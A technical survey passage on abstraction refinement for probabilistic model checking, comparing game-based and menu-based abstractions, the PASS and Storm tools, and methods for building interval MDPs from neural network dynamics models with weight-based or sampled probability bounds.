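*Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Software* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2009) builds the game directly from a C program, without constructing the full MDP. The program may contain special functions for random and unspecified values. For example, coin(0.1) returns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, which can represent an unreliable network connection. An abstract state consists of a position in the program and a list of which predicates hold there.

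For each statement, a SAT solver, which finds solutions to formulas over true-or-false variables, enumerates player 1's options. Let u stand for the values of all program variables and α(u) for the list of predicates that hold for them. For the statement i = coin(p), the solver looks for lists a, a₀ and a₁ for which some u satisfies

$$\alpha(u)=a\ \wedge\ \alpha(u[i\mapsto 0])=a_0\ \wedge\ \alpha(u[i\mapsto 1])=a_1$$

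where u[i ↦ 0] is u with i set to 0. Each solution gives player 1 one option in a, which leads to a₀ with probability 1 − p and to a₁ with probability p. The solver then excludes this solution and searches for the next until none are left. Like the predicate abstraction in the previous section, this avoids listing the concrete states, of which a program with only two 32-bit variables already has 2^64.

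Refinement again looks for an abstract state where player 1 chooses differently for the two bounds. It then adds a predicate that separates the program states behind the two choices. Kattenbelt and colleagues illustrate this with a loop that sends zero, one or two messages and stops at the first failure. Each message fails with probability 0.1, so the maximum probability of a failure is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. The first abstraction records only whether a message has failed and whether the counter c of remaining messages is 0. After the program subtracts 1 from c, player 1 can decide whether any messages are left. For the upper bound, player 1 always decides that there are, so the loop continues until a message fails and the bound is 1. The lower bound is 0.1. The weakest precondition of "c is 0" under this subtraction is "c is 1". Adding this predicate raises the lower bound to 0.19, and one more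 refinement lowers the upper bound to 0.19 too.

The method succeeded on two real network programs of about 1,000 lines each, a ping client and a file transfer client. Kattenbelt and colleagues replaced the low-level system functions with simple random or unspecified behaviour and checked three properties of each program, such as the maximum probability of receiving no reply to a ping. With the best settings, each check took under 100 seconds and needed between 16 and 51 predicates. For one property of the retransmission protocol, the game method needed 6 predicates and took under a second, while PASS, the tool of Hermanns and colleagues, had needed 25 and taken about 5 seconds.

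Success depended on which abstract state the method refined. For one property of the ping client, choosing the state nearest to the start took 87 seconds. Choosing the state with the largest gap between its bounds did not finish within an hour, because the method kept refining abstract states that no real run could reach. Kattenbelt later reduced this problem by excluding states that the previous abstraction had shown to be unreachable, which cut one ping check from 460 to 46 seconds. The refinement may still never terminate for some programs.

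Computing a lower bound as well as an upper bound also takes more work. Programs often begin with loops that read their input or prepare data. To obtain a lower bound above zero, the abstraction has to show that these loops end, and Kattenbelt found that this often took a lot of work. An upper bound can take much less when failure is rare. For one property of the retransmission protocol, five refinements showed that the probability was at most 0.0008%. This took the same time for files of 16, 32 and 64 pieces because the last few passes through the loop were enough to establish the bound.

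Gaiser and Esparza also use games to compute the four bounds, but they do not require predicates. Their construction works with any abstract domain, meaning any suitable way of describing sets of program states.

Kattenbelt assumes, as the path test does, that the probabilities of a random choice do not depend on the current values of the variables. A neural network with Gaussian noise usually violates this assumption. Player 1 then has infinitely many different options within one grid cell, so merging identical options does not make the game finite.

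Game-based abstraction refinement can handle continuous states when the dynamics are linear. *Temporal Logic Control for Stochastic Linear Systems using Abstraction Refinement* (2014) refines games for systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and the control input, plus noise. Solving the game identifies the regions and actions that need refinement, and because the dynamics are linear, the new regions can be computed as polytopes (shapes with flat sides). A neural network is generally not linear, so its regions need not have such simple boundaries, and a verifier has to approximate both the regions and the transition probabilities.

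## Menu-based abstraction: choosing the action first

In game-based abstraction, player 1 picks a concrete state and player 2 then picks an action. Player 1 can have very many options in one group. Wachter and Zhang reverse the order in *Best Probabilistic Transformers* (2010). Player 1 picks an action, player 2 picks a concrete state in the group, and that state's distribution for the action determines the next group. They called the method parallel abstraction because it abstracts each action separately and then combines the results. Later papers call it menu-based abstraction because player 1 chooses from a menu of actions.

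The players have swapped roles. Player 1 now has the same aim as the concrete strategy, and player 2's aim determines whether the result is a lower or an upper bound.

In the example with a driver who can brake or steer, the new order changes none of the four bounds. For the lower bound on the maximum, player 1 steers, because steering leads to a crash with probability at least 0.10 in both kinds of skid, while braking guarantees only 0.04. This gives 3.53%, as before.

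The order matters if the more dangerous action depends on the state. Suppose braking leads to a crash with probability 0.20 in a severe skid and 0.04 in a mild one, and steering has these probabilities reversed. The most dangerous concrete strategy then crashes with probability 0.20 in either skid, which gives an overall crash probability of 7.06%. Game-based abstraction finds this value exactly, because player 2 chooses the action after learning which skid it is. In the menu-based game, player 1 must choose the action first, and player 2 can respond with the skid in which that action is less dangerous, so the lower bound on the maximum falls to 1.41%. For the same reason, the upper bound on the minimum rises from 1.41% to 7.06%.

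In return, player 1's strategy is easier to use as a controller. It fixes one action for the whole group, so a controller can follow it without distinguishing severe skids from mild ones.

### Actions that are not always available

In the program for the original chain, the command "slide" is available only in u and "drift" only in v. If player 1 picks "slide" in E, the run may be in v, where that command is unavailable. Wachter and Zhang handle this with an extra vertex, ⋆, which a run can never leave. Player 2 may move there whenever the group contains a state where the chosen action is unavailable.

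The value of ⋆ always counts against player 1. It is 0 when player 1 maximises the probability of a crash and 1 when player 1 minimises it. For the maximum, the lower bound is 0 because player 2 can answer either command with ⋆. The upper bound is 7.06%, which results when player 2 cooperates and picks u's distribution after "slide". For the minimum, the lower bound is 1.41%, from "drift" in v. The upper bound is 30% because player 2 moves to ⋆, so every run that enters E counts as a crash.

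Without ⋆, the bounds would be wrong. Picking "slide" would force the run into u and give a lower bound of 7.06% on the maximum, although the true value is 2.35%. Picking "drift" would likewise give an upper bound of 1.41% on the minimum. Dehnert and colleagues show the same error in another example, where the game without ⋆ gives an upper bound of 0.2 for a state whose minimum probability is 0.5.

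The maximum therefore lies in [0, 7.06%] and the minimum in [1.41%, 30%]. Because the original model is a Markov chain, which has no nondeterminism, its minimum and maximum are equal. Their shared value lies in both intervals, so it is between 1.41% and 7.06%, which is as precise as the game-based result. With a threshold of 1%, the combined intervals prove that the chain is unsafe, but the bounds on the maximum alone do not.

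The loss also depends on how the modeller names the actions. If both states used a single command, "skid", ⋆ would be unreachable and the menu-based game would give [1.41%, 7.06%] for both the minimum and the maximum.

### Best transformers

Wachter and Zhang compare the precision of the two methods using abstract interpretation, a general theory of sound approximation. A transformer performs one round of the calculation that solves the reachability equation, taking a value for each state and returning the equation's right-hand side. An abstract transformer does this with one value for each group of states.

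The best transformer is the tightest sound update for a given partition. It gives every concrete state the value of its group, applies the concrete update to each state, and then keeps the highest result in each group for an upper bound or the lowest for a lower bound. Let μ̄ₛ,ₐ be the distribution over groups that results from action a in state s, and w(q′) the current value of group q′. The result of taking a in s is

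$$r(s,a)=\sum_{q'}\bar\mu_{s,a}(q')\,w(q')$$

For the upper bound on the maximum, the best transformer returns the highest r(s, a) over all states s in the group and all their actions. Any smaller number would be below the concrete update's value for at least one of those states, so no sound update can be tighter.

Wachter and Zhang prove that game-based abstraction computes the best transformer for all four bounds. The menu-based game evaluates the same expressions, but with the action chosen before the state. The last two columns show the results for the original chain with separate commands.

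| Bound | Game-based | Menu-based | Game-based result | Menu-based result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, minimum | min over s, min over a | min over a, min over s | 1.41% | 1.41% |
| Upper, minimum | max over s, min over a | min over a, max over s | 7.06% | 30% |
| Lower, maximum | min over s, max over a | max over a, min over s | 1.41% | 0% |
| Upper, maximum | max over s, max over a | max over a, max over s | 7.06% | 7.06% |

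Swapping two minima or two maxima does not change the result, so menu-based abstraction also attains the best transformer in the first and last rows. Swapping a minimum and a maximum can change it. If every action is available in every state of the group, then

$$\max_a\min_s r(s,a)\ \le\ \min_s\max_a r(s,a)$$

and the menu-based lower bound on the maximum may be too low. The upper bound on the minimum may be too high for the same reason, and unavailable actions can widen both gaps.

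Menu-based abstraction gives the same upper bound on the maximum as game-based abstraction with the same partition, so it proves safety in exactly the same cases. But it may fail to confirm a real breach that game-based abstraction would confirm.

"Best" applies only to a given partition. All four game-based bounds for the chain differ from the true 2.35%, because a single value for E cannot record how often each kind of skid occurs. A finer partition can also make up for the weaker menu-based bounds. Dehnert and colleagues give an example in which the game-based method places the minimum in [0, 0.2] and the menu-based method only in [0, 1]. They also state a theorem that any finite partition can be refined into another finite partition whose menu-based bounds are at least as tight as the game-based bounds on the original. The theorem does not limit how many more groups this takes.

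### What the weaker bounds save

In the menu-based game, player 2 has one vertex for each group and each action available somewhere in that group. If A(q) is the set of these actions, the total is

$$\sum_{q}|A(q)|$$

In the game-based form, player 2 needs a vertex for each distinct set of distributions that a concrete state can have. The number of possible sets is exponential in the number of distributions.

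Wachter and Zhang illustrate this with a program that has two integer variables, x and y. In one group of states, x is positive and y can be any integer. Command a copies y into x, so the next group depends on whether y is negative, zero or positive. Command b is available only if x is greater than 10. The concrete states in the group therefore differ in the sign of y and in whether b is available, giving six combinations. Game-based abstraction needs six vertices for player 2, while menu-based abstraction needs two, one for a and one for b. With ten commands whose guards can hold or fail independently, game-based abstraction could need about a thousand vertices for one group, compared with ten for menu-based abstraction.

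Menu-based abstraction reduces solver work as well as the number of vertices. To find the six combinations, the game-based construction must determine which outcomes of a can occur in the same state as b. The menu-based construction queries the SMT solver about each command separately and needs no more solver calls than the merged abstraction in the first version of PASS.

### Refining where player 2 disagrees

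Refinement follows the same idea as in game-based abstraction, except that player 2 now makes the artificial choice. Wachter and Zhang look for a group whose bounds differ and an action where player 2 makes different choices for the lower and upper bounds. If one of the choices is ⋆, the action's guard becomes a new predicate. In the running example, this separates u from v.

If neither choice is ⋆, the two choices lead to groups that differ in at least one predicate. The method then adds the weakest precondition of this predicate under the command.

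Wachter and Zhang demonstrate this with a program that first sets a counter x to either 1,000 or 2. In each later round, the program subtracts 1 from x with probability 0.3 and otherwise stops. The maximum probability that x reaches 0 is 0.3², or 9%, which comes from starting at 2.

The first abstraction puts all positive values of x into one group. For the upper bound, player 2 acts as if x were 1, so a single subtraction is enough and the probability is 30%. For the lower bound, player 2 acts as if x stayed positive after every subtraction, so the probability is 0. The two choices differ in whether x ≥ 1 still holds after the subtraction. It does if x ≥ 2 holds before, so x ≥ 2 becomes the new predicate. The next round adds x ≥ 3 in the same way.

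| Latest predicate | Bounds on the maximum from the start |
|---|---|
| x ≥ 1 | [0, 30%] |
| x ≥ 2 | [0, 9%] |
| x ≥ 3 | [9%, 9%] |

In the last abstraction, x = 2 has its own group, with an exact probability of 9%. The choice to start at 1,000 leads to the group x ≥ 3, whose bounds are still [0, 2.7%]. Since the upper bound is below 9%, player 1 will never prefer that start, and the bounds don't need to be tighter. The refinement therefore stops with nine abstract states, whereas the concrete program can reach 2,003.

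### PASS 2.0

Wachter and Zhang built the method into PASS 2.0 and compared it with PASS 1.0, which tests counterexamples path by path. They counted a result as successful if the lower and upper bounds differed by less than 10^-6. PASS 2.0 succeeded on all eight properties in the table.

| Property | PASS 1.0 | PASS 2.0 | Bounds from PASS 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless LAN, first | 72 s | 43 s | upper bound only |
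| Wireless LAN, second | 306 s | 115 s | upper bound only |
| Ethernet, first | 38 s | 10 s | upper bound only |
| Ethernet, second | 11 s | 5 s | upper bound only |
| Retransmission, first | 21 s | 27 s | both correct |
| Retransmission, second | 3 s | 1 s | both correct |
| Sliding window, first | 87 s | 18 s | lower 90% too low, upper 45% too high |
| Sliding window, second | 89 s | 2 s | both correct |

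PASS 2.0 was slower on only one property, even though it computes two bounds. Wachter and Zhang explain that it uses the gap between the bounds to refine the abstraction where precision is missing, so the final abstractions are smaller. Because the comparison is between complete tools, it does not show how much of the gain comes from the new game and how much from the new refinement.

PASS 2.0 can also compute minimum probabilities, which PASS 1.0 could not. It took 1.3 seconds on the Zeroconf address protocol and 5 seconds on the Herman benchmark. The game-based tool of Kattenbelt and colleagues took 1.97 and 33.5 seconds on a faster machine.

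### Decision diagrams and other abstract domains

PASS stores part of its model state by state. *Accelerating Predicate Abstraction for Probabilistic Automata* (Bohlender, 2014) presents the first version of the method that uses decision diagrams throughout, implemented in Storm. Bohlender found that the first few refinements usually just added the guards of the commands, so his version includes all guards from the start. Every group then contains only states with the same available actions, and ⋆ becomes unreachable. This removes the loss due to unavailable actions but not the loss due to the order of the choices.

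On a wireless LAN model with 8,690,343 concrete states, the game had 31,914 vertices. Storm completed the whole refinement loop in 2 minutes and 14 seconds, while PRISM took 11 minutes and 38 seconds just to build the concrete model. On four small models with between 272 and 9,003 states, the games had more vertices in total than the concrete models had states, and PRISM checked each model in about a second. Bohlender also had to break compound conditions into simpler predicates. Without this step, the solver could not finish solving the constraints for two of the models within 30 minutes.

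According to *A storm is Coming* (2017), Storm's abstraction-refinement engine also uses decision diagrams and reduces possibly infinite models to finite games. It builds these games directly from the model's source description (*The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*).

Menu-based abstraction needs named actions, but the random delays in the models of *MeGARA* have none. The method therefore uses the game-based order for states with delays and the menu-based order for the rest. For a model of the Google File System with 30 servers, it reduced 16,156 states to three and cut the running time from just over three hours to under four minutes. With 20 servers and a possible hardware disaster, it reduced 7,176 states only to 3,164, and the running time rose from about 29 minutes to 37.

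Gaiser and Esparza's construction for arbitrary abstract domains is based on the menu-based game. In one of their examples, a program tries to receive up to 100 packets, and the connection breaks with probability 0.01 at each attempt. If it breaks before the first packet arrives, the environment decides whether the program fails or starts again. The maximum probability of failure is therefore 0.01, and the minimum is 0.

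The concrete model has more than 400 states. Gaiser and Esparza replace the exact number of packets with an interval. To stop the interval from growing at every pass through the loop, they use widening, which jumps to a larger interval, here from 0 to infinity. With the first abstraction, the maximum is only known to lie in [1%, 100%]. Delaying the widening until after the second pass gives a maximum of exactly 1% and a minimum in [0, 1%].

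This method refines an abstraction by delaying more widenings. Delaying them to the same depth everywhere ignores the probabilities, so Gaiser and Esparza also rank the places where they could delay a widening. They multiply the probability of the path to each place by the gap between its bounds, and start with the largest products. The abstract states may overlap, unlike the groups of a partition, so Gaiser and Esparza needed a new proof that the bounds are sound.

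The choice of domain can matter more than the choice of game. In another of their programs, a variable starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability and then moves up or down in steps of 5. The goal is to find the probability that it stops at 1. A domain that records remainders shows that a run starting at 0 can never stop at 1, and it gave precise bounds after one iteration. PASS could only place the probability between 0.5 and 0.7 after ten minutes. But PASS was faster than the interval domain on Zeroconf, because a few predicates describe that protocol well.

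The game-based order, in which the opponent resolves the abstraction first, is also still used. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses it and adds action labels to generate a policy from the result.

For a neural network with Gaussian noise, the menu-based game is usually infinite, like the game-based one. But the menu-based game keeps all the distributions for one action together, and a verifier can compute lower and upper bounds on their probabilities for each next group, which gives an interval MDP.

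## Building a finite interval model from a neural network

For the transition from an abstract state q to an abstract state q′ under an action a, an interval MDP needs a lower bound P̌ and an upper bound P̂ that hold for every concrete state in q:

$$\check P(q,a,q')\le\min_{s\in q}T_a(q'\mid s),\qquad \max_{s\in q}T_a(q'\mid s)\le\hat P(q,a,q')$$

Here T_a(q′ | s) is the probability that the learned model moves from the concrete state s into the region q′ under action a. A verifier can calculate the bounds from the network's weights or estimate them from samples.

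### Calculating the bounds from the weights

Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, took the first route. In their models, each action a has its own trained network f_a, and the next state is the network's output plus Gaussian noise with a fixed covariance Σ. For one concrete state, the transition probability is then an integral over the target region:

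$$T_a(q'\mid s)=\int_{q'}\mathcal N\big(y\mid f_a(s),\Sigma\big)\,dy$$

This integral is easy to evaluate for a single s, but f_a(s) varies within the cell q, and finding the exact range of a nonlinear network over a cell takes too much computation. Adams and colleagues therefore enclose the range in a slightly larger set, in three steps.

1. They change coordinates so that the noise is independent in each dimension and has variance 1, and they lay the grid in these new coordinates. The integral over a grid cell becomes a product of one-dimensional integrals.
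2. They use a technique from neural network verification to find two linear functions, one that stays below the network everywhere in q and one that stays above it. Evaluating both at the corners of q is enough to enclose all the outputs.
3. Within this enclosure, they look for the outputs that give the highest and lowest probability of landing in q′. In each dimension, a Gaussian puts the most probability on an interval when its mean is as close as possible to the interval's centre, and the least when its mean is as far away as possible.

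Suppose the state is a single number, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the outputs for a cell lie between 1.8 and 2.3. The target cell runs from 2 to 3. The probability of landing in it is highest, at 37.6%, for an output of 2.3, which is closest to the target cell's centre, and lowest, at 30.6%, for an output of 1.8, which is farthest from it. The interval for this transition is therefore [0.306, 0.376].

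These bounds hold for every state in the cell, so they need no confidence level. They can be wider than necessary if the linear functions fit the network loosely. Smaller cells reduce both this slack and the variation within each cell.

The largest model that Adams and colleagues tried has a five-dimensional state and networks with five hidden layers of 100 neurons. The final abstraction had about 15,000 states and took two hours, including an hour and a half to compute the bounds. A three-dimensional car model with seven actions took 36 minutes and needed about 10,000 states, roughly a fifth as many as a uniform grid at the finest resolution. A model like Dreamer has far more than five state dimensions. Dreamer also relies on recurrent networks, which Adams and colleagues left to future work.

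Their method also requires noise with the same covariance everywhere, which rules out networks that predict a covariance for each state. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, use a construction with fewer restrictions on the noise. They write the next state as a function of the current state, the action and a noise value w with a known distribution, and divide the possible noise values into cells c with probabilities P(c). For each noise cell, they compute a set R_c that contains every next state reachable from q under a. The bounds follow by addition:

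$$\check P=\sum_{c:\,R_c\subseteq q'}P(c),\qquad \hat P=\sum_{c:\,R_c\cap q'\ne\emptyset}P(c)$$

A Gaussian whose covariance depends on the state fits this form, because it is a standard Gaussian stretched and shifted by state-dependent amounts. Gracia and Lahijanian tested the construction on conventional equations of motion and heating models. For a learned model, a verifier would have to compute the sets R_c with the kind of network enclosure that Adams and colleagues use.

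### Estimating the bounds from samples

If a network is too large to enclose tightly, a verifier can run the model for one step many times and count where it lands. Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest error bound. With N independent samples from one state, the probability that the true transition probability exceeds the observed frequency by more than ε is at most exp(−2Nε²), and the same holds in the other direction. To keep the chance of each such error below β̄, it is enough to take

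$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1/\bar\beta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

The running example has three non-final states with three transitions each, so it needs nine intervals, or 18 one-sided bounds. All 18 hold with 95% confidence if each fails with probability at most 0.05/18. An accuracy of ε = 0.01 then requires 29,431 samples from each state, and halving ε would require four times as many.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin whatever the observed frequency is. The Clopper–Pearson interval is usually narrower, because it uses the exact binomial distribution. If k of the N samples land in q′, its upper end is the value of p that solves

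$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{k}\binom{N}{\ell}p^{\ell}(1-p)^{N-\ell}=\bar\beta$$

The difference is largest for rare transitions. If none of the 29,431 samples lands in q′, the upper bound is 0.02%, compared with 1% from Hoeffding's inequality. The bound never reaches zero because, as Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, finite data cannot distinguish an impossible transition from one that did not occur in the sample. Even 0.02% per step can add up to almost 2% over 100 steps. Lowering the upper bound on one transition to bad below 10^-9 at the same confidence would take about 5.9 billion samples without a crash.

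A third option, scenario optimisation, computes a solution that satisfies the constraints from the samples and bounds the probability that this solution violates the constraint from a new sample. According to Nazeri and colleagues, Badings and colleagues used it in 2023 to build interval MDPs for systems with known linear dynamics and additive noise of unknown distribution. Because the dynamics are known, the samples only have to describe the noise. A neural network's dynamics are generally not linear, so this construction doesn't apply directly.

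All of these guarantees are statistical, meaning that the intervals contain the true probabilities with a stated confidence over the draw of the samples. But samples from one concrete state give no information about the other states in its cell. Suppose every sample for E comes from v, the mild skid. With an accuracy of 0.01, the upper bound on the crash probability would be 1.83%, which would appear to prove that the probability is below a threshold of 2%. The true probability is 2.35%. More samples from v would only increase the statistical confidence in the wrong answer. Spreading the samples over the whole cell isn't enough either, because their average depends on how often each starting state was chosen, while the interval has to cover the most dangerous state.

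*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the next state can change as the current state changes. If this constant is L, two concrete states a distance d apart have next states at most L·d apart under the same action and noise. The verifier can therefore replace each sampled next state with a ball that contains the next states of the whole cell for that noise value. It counts the balls that lie entirely inside q′ for the lower bound and those that touch q′ for the upper bound, and applies Clopper–Pearson to both counts.

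For example, if 300 of 1,000 balls lie inside q′ and 400 touch it, the interval at 99.5% confidence is about [0.26, 0.44]. If these proportions stayed the same, unlimited samples would narrow it only to [0.30, 0.40]. The remaining width is abstraction error, and reducing it requires smaller cells.

On a car-parking benchmark, Nazeri and colleagues used 200 million samples and 72 minutes to build an abstraction of only 144 states. The model has fewer than 10,000 transitions, and each interval fails with probability at most 0.05/10,000, so all of them hold together with at least 95% confidence. At first, the balls were too large to give useful results. They got informative results by computing the bounds on nine subcells of each cell and taking the lowest and highest.

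In that benchmark, the samples represent observations of the real system. The guarantee therefore covers the real system without a learned model, but someone has to supply a valid Lipschitz constant for the unknown dynamics. If the samples come from a learned model instead, a verifier can compute a bound on the constant from the weights and draw as many samples as computing resources allow. The result then applies only to the learned model, and Samari and colleagues note that the mismatch between an identified model and the true system remains difficult to quantify.

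### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

Adams and colleagues use one fixed set of weights for each action. If an ensemble's rollouts redraw the network at every step, a verifier can bound each network separately, then average the lower bounds together and the upper bounds together.

Averaging the networks' probabilities at each step is wrong if a rollout keeps one network throughout. Suppose a vehicle leaves the road when it drifts left in two successive steps, and the two networks in an ensemble give a drift probability of 0.1 and 0.5. If the network changes at random at every step, the probability of leaving the road is 0.3², or 9%. If it stays the same, the probability is the average of 0.1² and 0.5², or 13%, which would exceed a safety threshold of 10%. Verifying the model with a fixed network requires a copy of each abstract state for each network.

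Using the single interval [0.1, 0.5] for both networks takes less computation. An interval MDP allows a new distribution at each visit, so the bounds on the probability of leaving the road are 1% and 25%. These bounds are valid for both kinds of rollout but are too wide to show whether the 10% threshold holds.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. If the network draws new weights at each step, they act as extra noise, and each sample can include a draw of the weights. The Lipschitz constant must then hold for every possible draw, but no finite constant does if the weights are Gaussian. One solution is to set aside a small fraction of extreme draws and assume they lead to the worst outcome. If the network instead keeps the same weights for a whole rollout, they become part of the state, and no grid can cover thousands of extra dimensions.

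### Robust value iteration

Once the intervals are in place, the model works as a game. A strategy picks an action a in the abstract state q. An opponent, usually called nature or the adversary, then picks any distribution γ over next states that respects the bounds:

$$\Gamma(q,a)=\Big\{\gamma:\ \check P(q,a,q')\le\gamma(q')\le\hat P(q,a,q')\text{ for all }q',\ \ \sum_{q'}\gamma(q')=1\Big\}$$

Robust value iteration computes the result. It starts with the value 1 for bad states and 0 for all others. To find an upper bound on the maximum crash probability, it repeats the following update for every state that is not bad:

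$$x_{k+1}(q)=\max_{a}\ \max_{\gamma\in\Gamma(q,a)}\ \sum_{q'}\gamma(q')\,x_k(q')$$

For the lower bound, nature minimises and the second maximum becomes a minimum. A claim about h steps requires h updates. Proving safety over unlimited time again requires the final check for upper bounds from the background section.

The set Γ(q, a) contains infinitely many distributions. An optimal one always lies at a corner, but the set can have a huge number of corners. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that yields almost 3.9 million corners for an action with 21 next states, each with the interval [1/22, 3/22].

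Sorting the next states by value avoids this search. The algorithm gives every next state its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability starting with the most dangerous state, filling each one up to its upper bound before moving to the next. This maximises the sum because moving probability from a more dangerous state to a less dangerous one cannot increase it. When nature minimises, the algorithm starts with the least dangerous state instead.

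The action is chosen before the distribution, as in menu-based abstraction. Nature may choose any distribution within the interval bounds, whereas player 2 in the menu-based game must choose the distribution of a concrete state in the group. The resulting upper bounds can therefore be higher, and the lower bounds lower, than in the menu-based game.

Suppose every concrete state in a cell moves to a skid region with probability 0.20, and the grid divides this region into a left and a right half. Some states can reach only the left half and others only the right, so each half has the interval [0, 0.20]. The remaining probability goes to two other cells, each with the interval [0.30, 0.50]. Nature can then assign 0.20 to each half and 0.30 to each of the other cells. This gives the skid region a total probability of 0.40, twice the probability from any concrete state in the cell.

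Intervals that start at zero also allow nature to remove a transition. Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if every transition with a positive upper bound also has a positive lower bound, which rules this out. Over an unlimited time span, an unstable model can be useless. If nature can remove every transition to the goal, and every state has a transition to bad with a positive upper bound, nature can keep the run going until it crashes, so the upper bound on the crash probability is 100%.

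### Proved, refuted or undecided

As in game-based refinement, the bounds on the maximum crash probability can prove a threshold property, refute it or leave it undecided. With sampled intervals, a proof or refutation holds only with the stated confidence. Adams and colleagues sort initial states in a similar way by whether their controller succeeds with probability at least 0.95. A negative result applies only to the controller they computed, so another controller might still succeed.

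In the running example, suppose that every estimated probability is uncertain by 0.01. If E contains both kinds of skid, the interval for the probability of moving from E to bad runs from 0.03, which is v's estimate minus 0.01, to 0.21, which is u's estimate plus 0.01. In the worst case, s0 moves to E with probability 0.31, and E moves to bad with probability 0.21 and back to s0 with probability 0.50. Solving x(s0) = 0.31 × (0.21 + 0.50·x(s0)) gives an upper bound of 0.0651/0.845, or 7.70%. Compared with the bounds for exact probabilities, the upper bound rises from 7.06% to 7.70% and the lower bound falls from 1.41% to 1.02%.

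Now suppose the refinement separates u from v. For the upper bound, the sorting step distributes the probability from s0 as follows.

| Next state | Its crash probability | Interval | First share | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 22.5% | [0.04, 0.06] | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| v | 6.5% | [0.24, 0.26] | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| goal | 0% | [0.69, 0.71] | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.97. Of the remaining 0.03, u gets 0.02, the most its interval allows, and v gets 0.01. The same step gives crash probabilities of 0.21 in u and 0.05 in v, and a 0.50 probability of returning to s0 from either. The upper bound is therefore (0.06 × 0.21 + 0.25 × 0.05)/(1 − 0.31 × 0.50), or 2.97%. Reversing the order gives a lower bound of 1.77%.

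| Threshold | E unsplit: [1.02%, 7.70%] | u and v separate: [1.77%, 2.97%] |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | proved | proved |
| 5% | undecided | proved |
| 2.5% | undecided | undecided |
| 1.5% | undecided | refuted |
| 1% | refuted | refuted |

The split settles the 5% threshold but not the 2.5% one, although the true value is 2.35%. Because u and v are single concrete states, they can't be split further, and only more accurate estimates can help. The uncertainty would have to fall from 0.01 to about 0.0024, which by Hoeffding's formula takes roughly 500,000 samples from each state instead of 29,431. Clopper–Pearson intervals need fewer samples here. If the observed frequencies matched the true probabilities, the original samples would already give an upper bound of about 2.6%, and fewer than 100,000 from each state would be enough to prove the 2.5% threshold.

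In a learned model with continuous states, the verifier can always split cells further. But with a fixed set of samples, splitting a cell in half leaves each half with about half the samples, so its sampling error grows by a factor of about 1.4. Splitting also adds intervals that must all hold at once, so each one needs a higher confidence level. Refining a cell whose interval is wide mostly because of sampling error can therefore make the result worse.

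### Finer grids that loosen the bounds

Even without sampling error, a split does not always tighten an interval model. In the skid region example, the undivided region had the exact probability 0.20, and nature could choose 0.40 only once the grid divided it. Adams and colleagues state that their error decreases monotonically as the cells get smaller. This is reasonable to expect for very fine grids, but it can fail for an individual split if the cell where the transition starts stays the same.

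D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri found a related effect in models with random timers (*Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction*, 2026). Their abstraction draws an interval for each timer at random and lets the strategy choose the exact value inside it. In their example, timer x runs out at a uniformly random time between 3 and 4, and timer y between 0 and 4. The probability that x runs out first is 1/8. Dividing y's range into [0, 2] and [2, 4] gives an upper bound of 1/2, because x can run out first whenever y falls in the second interval. Dividing it into [0, 1], [1, 3] and [3, 4] raises the bound to 3/4, although none of these intervals is wider than the earlier ones.

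The effect doesn't depend on [1, 3] meeting x's range only at the point 3, which has probability zero. With boundaries at 1.05 and 3.05, the intervals are still no wider than 2, they overlap x's range in more than a single point, and the upper bound is 73.75%.

The second division drops the old boundary at 2. D'Argenio and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that the bounds would never get worse if a refinement kept all the old boundaries. For interval MDPs, the skid region shows that keeping the boundaries isn't enough. A simple safeguard is to keep each region's old bounds on the maximum crash probability and use the tighter of the old and new bounds, since a valid bound stays valid after a split.

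Finer intervals usually tighten the upper bound but enlarge the abstraction. For one of D'Argenio and colleagues' automata, where the true maximum is 0.75, going from 20 to 100 intervals per timer lowered the upper bound from 0.775 to 0.755 and increased the abstraction from 3,589 states to 82,657.

### Tighter alternatives to intervals

Separate intervals for each region don't capture how the probabilities of neighbouring regions depend on each other. Gracia and Lahijanian illustrate this with six regions in a row and five noise cells, each with probability 1/5. The first noise cell leads to region 1 or 2, the second to region 2 or 3, and so on up to region 5 or 6. Suppose regions 1 to 3 are dangerous. The upper bounds are 1/5 for region 1 and 2/5 each for regions 2 and 3. These add up to 1, so the intervals allow all the probability to fall in the dangerous regions. But the fourth and fifth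 noise cells never lead to those regions, so the true probability is at most 3/5.

One remedy is to add bounds for groups of regions. Gracia and Lahijanian call the resulting model a multi-interval MDP. If the groups are the pairs of neighbouring regions, the upper bound in this example falls from 100% to 80%. The sorting step no longer works in general, so each update requires solving linear programs.

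Their other model, a set-valued MDP, keeps the noise cells. Each noise cell c leads with its exact probability P(c) to a set Q_c of regions, and nature picks one region from each set. The worst value for an action is then simply

$$\sum_{c}P(c)\,\max_{q'\in Q_c}x_k(q')$$

This gives 60% in the example and needs no linear program. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same regions and noise cells, the set-valued model is at least as tight as the multi-interval model, whatever groups the multi-interval model uses. The table compares the set-valued model with ordinary intervals, where the gap is the average difference between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success.

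| System | States | Noise cells | Gap, intervals | Gap, set-valued | Solving time, intervals | Solving time, set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D unicycle | 5,626 | 145 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 16.9 min | 4.5 min |
| 3D unicycle | 27,001 | 37 | 0.885 | 0.558 | 4.7 min | 10.6 min |
| 3D unicycle | 27,001 | 101 | 0.497 | 0.260 | 6.8 min | 24.4 min |
| Heating, four rooms | 20,737 | 257 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 1.1 min | 6.8 min |

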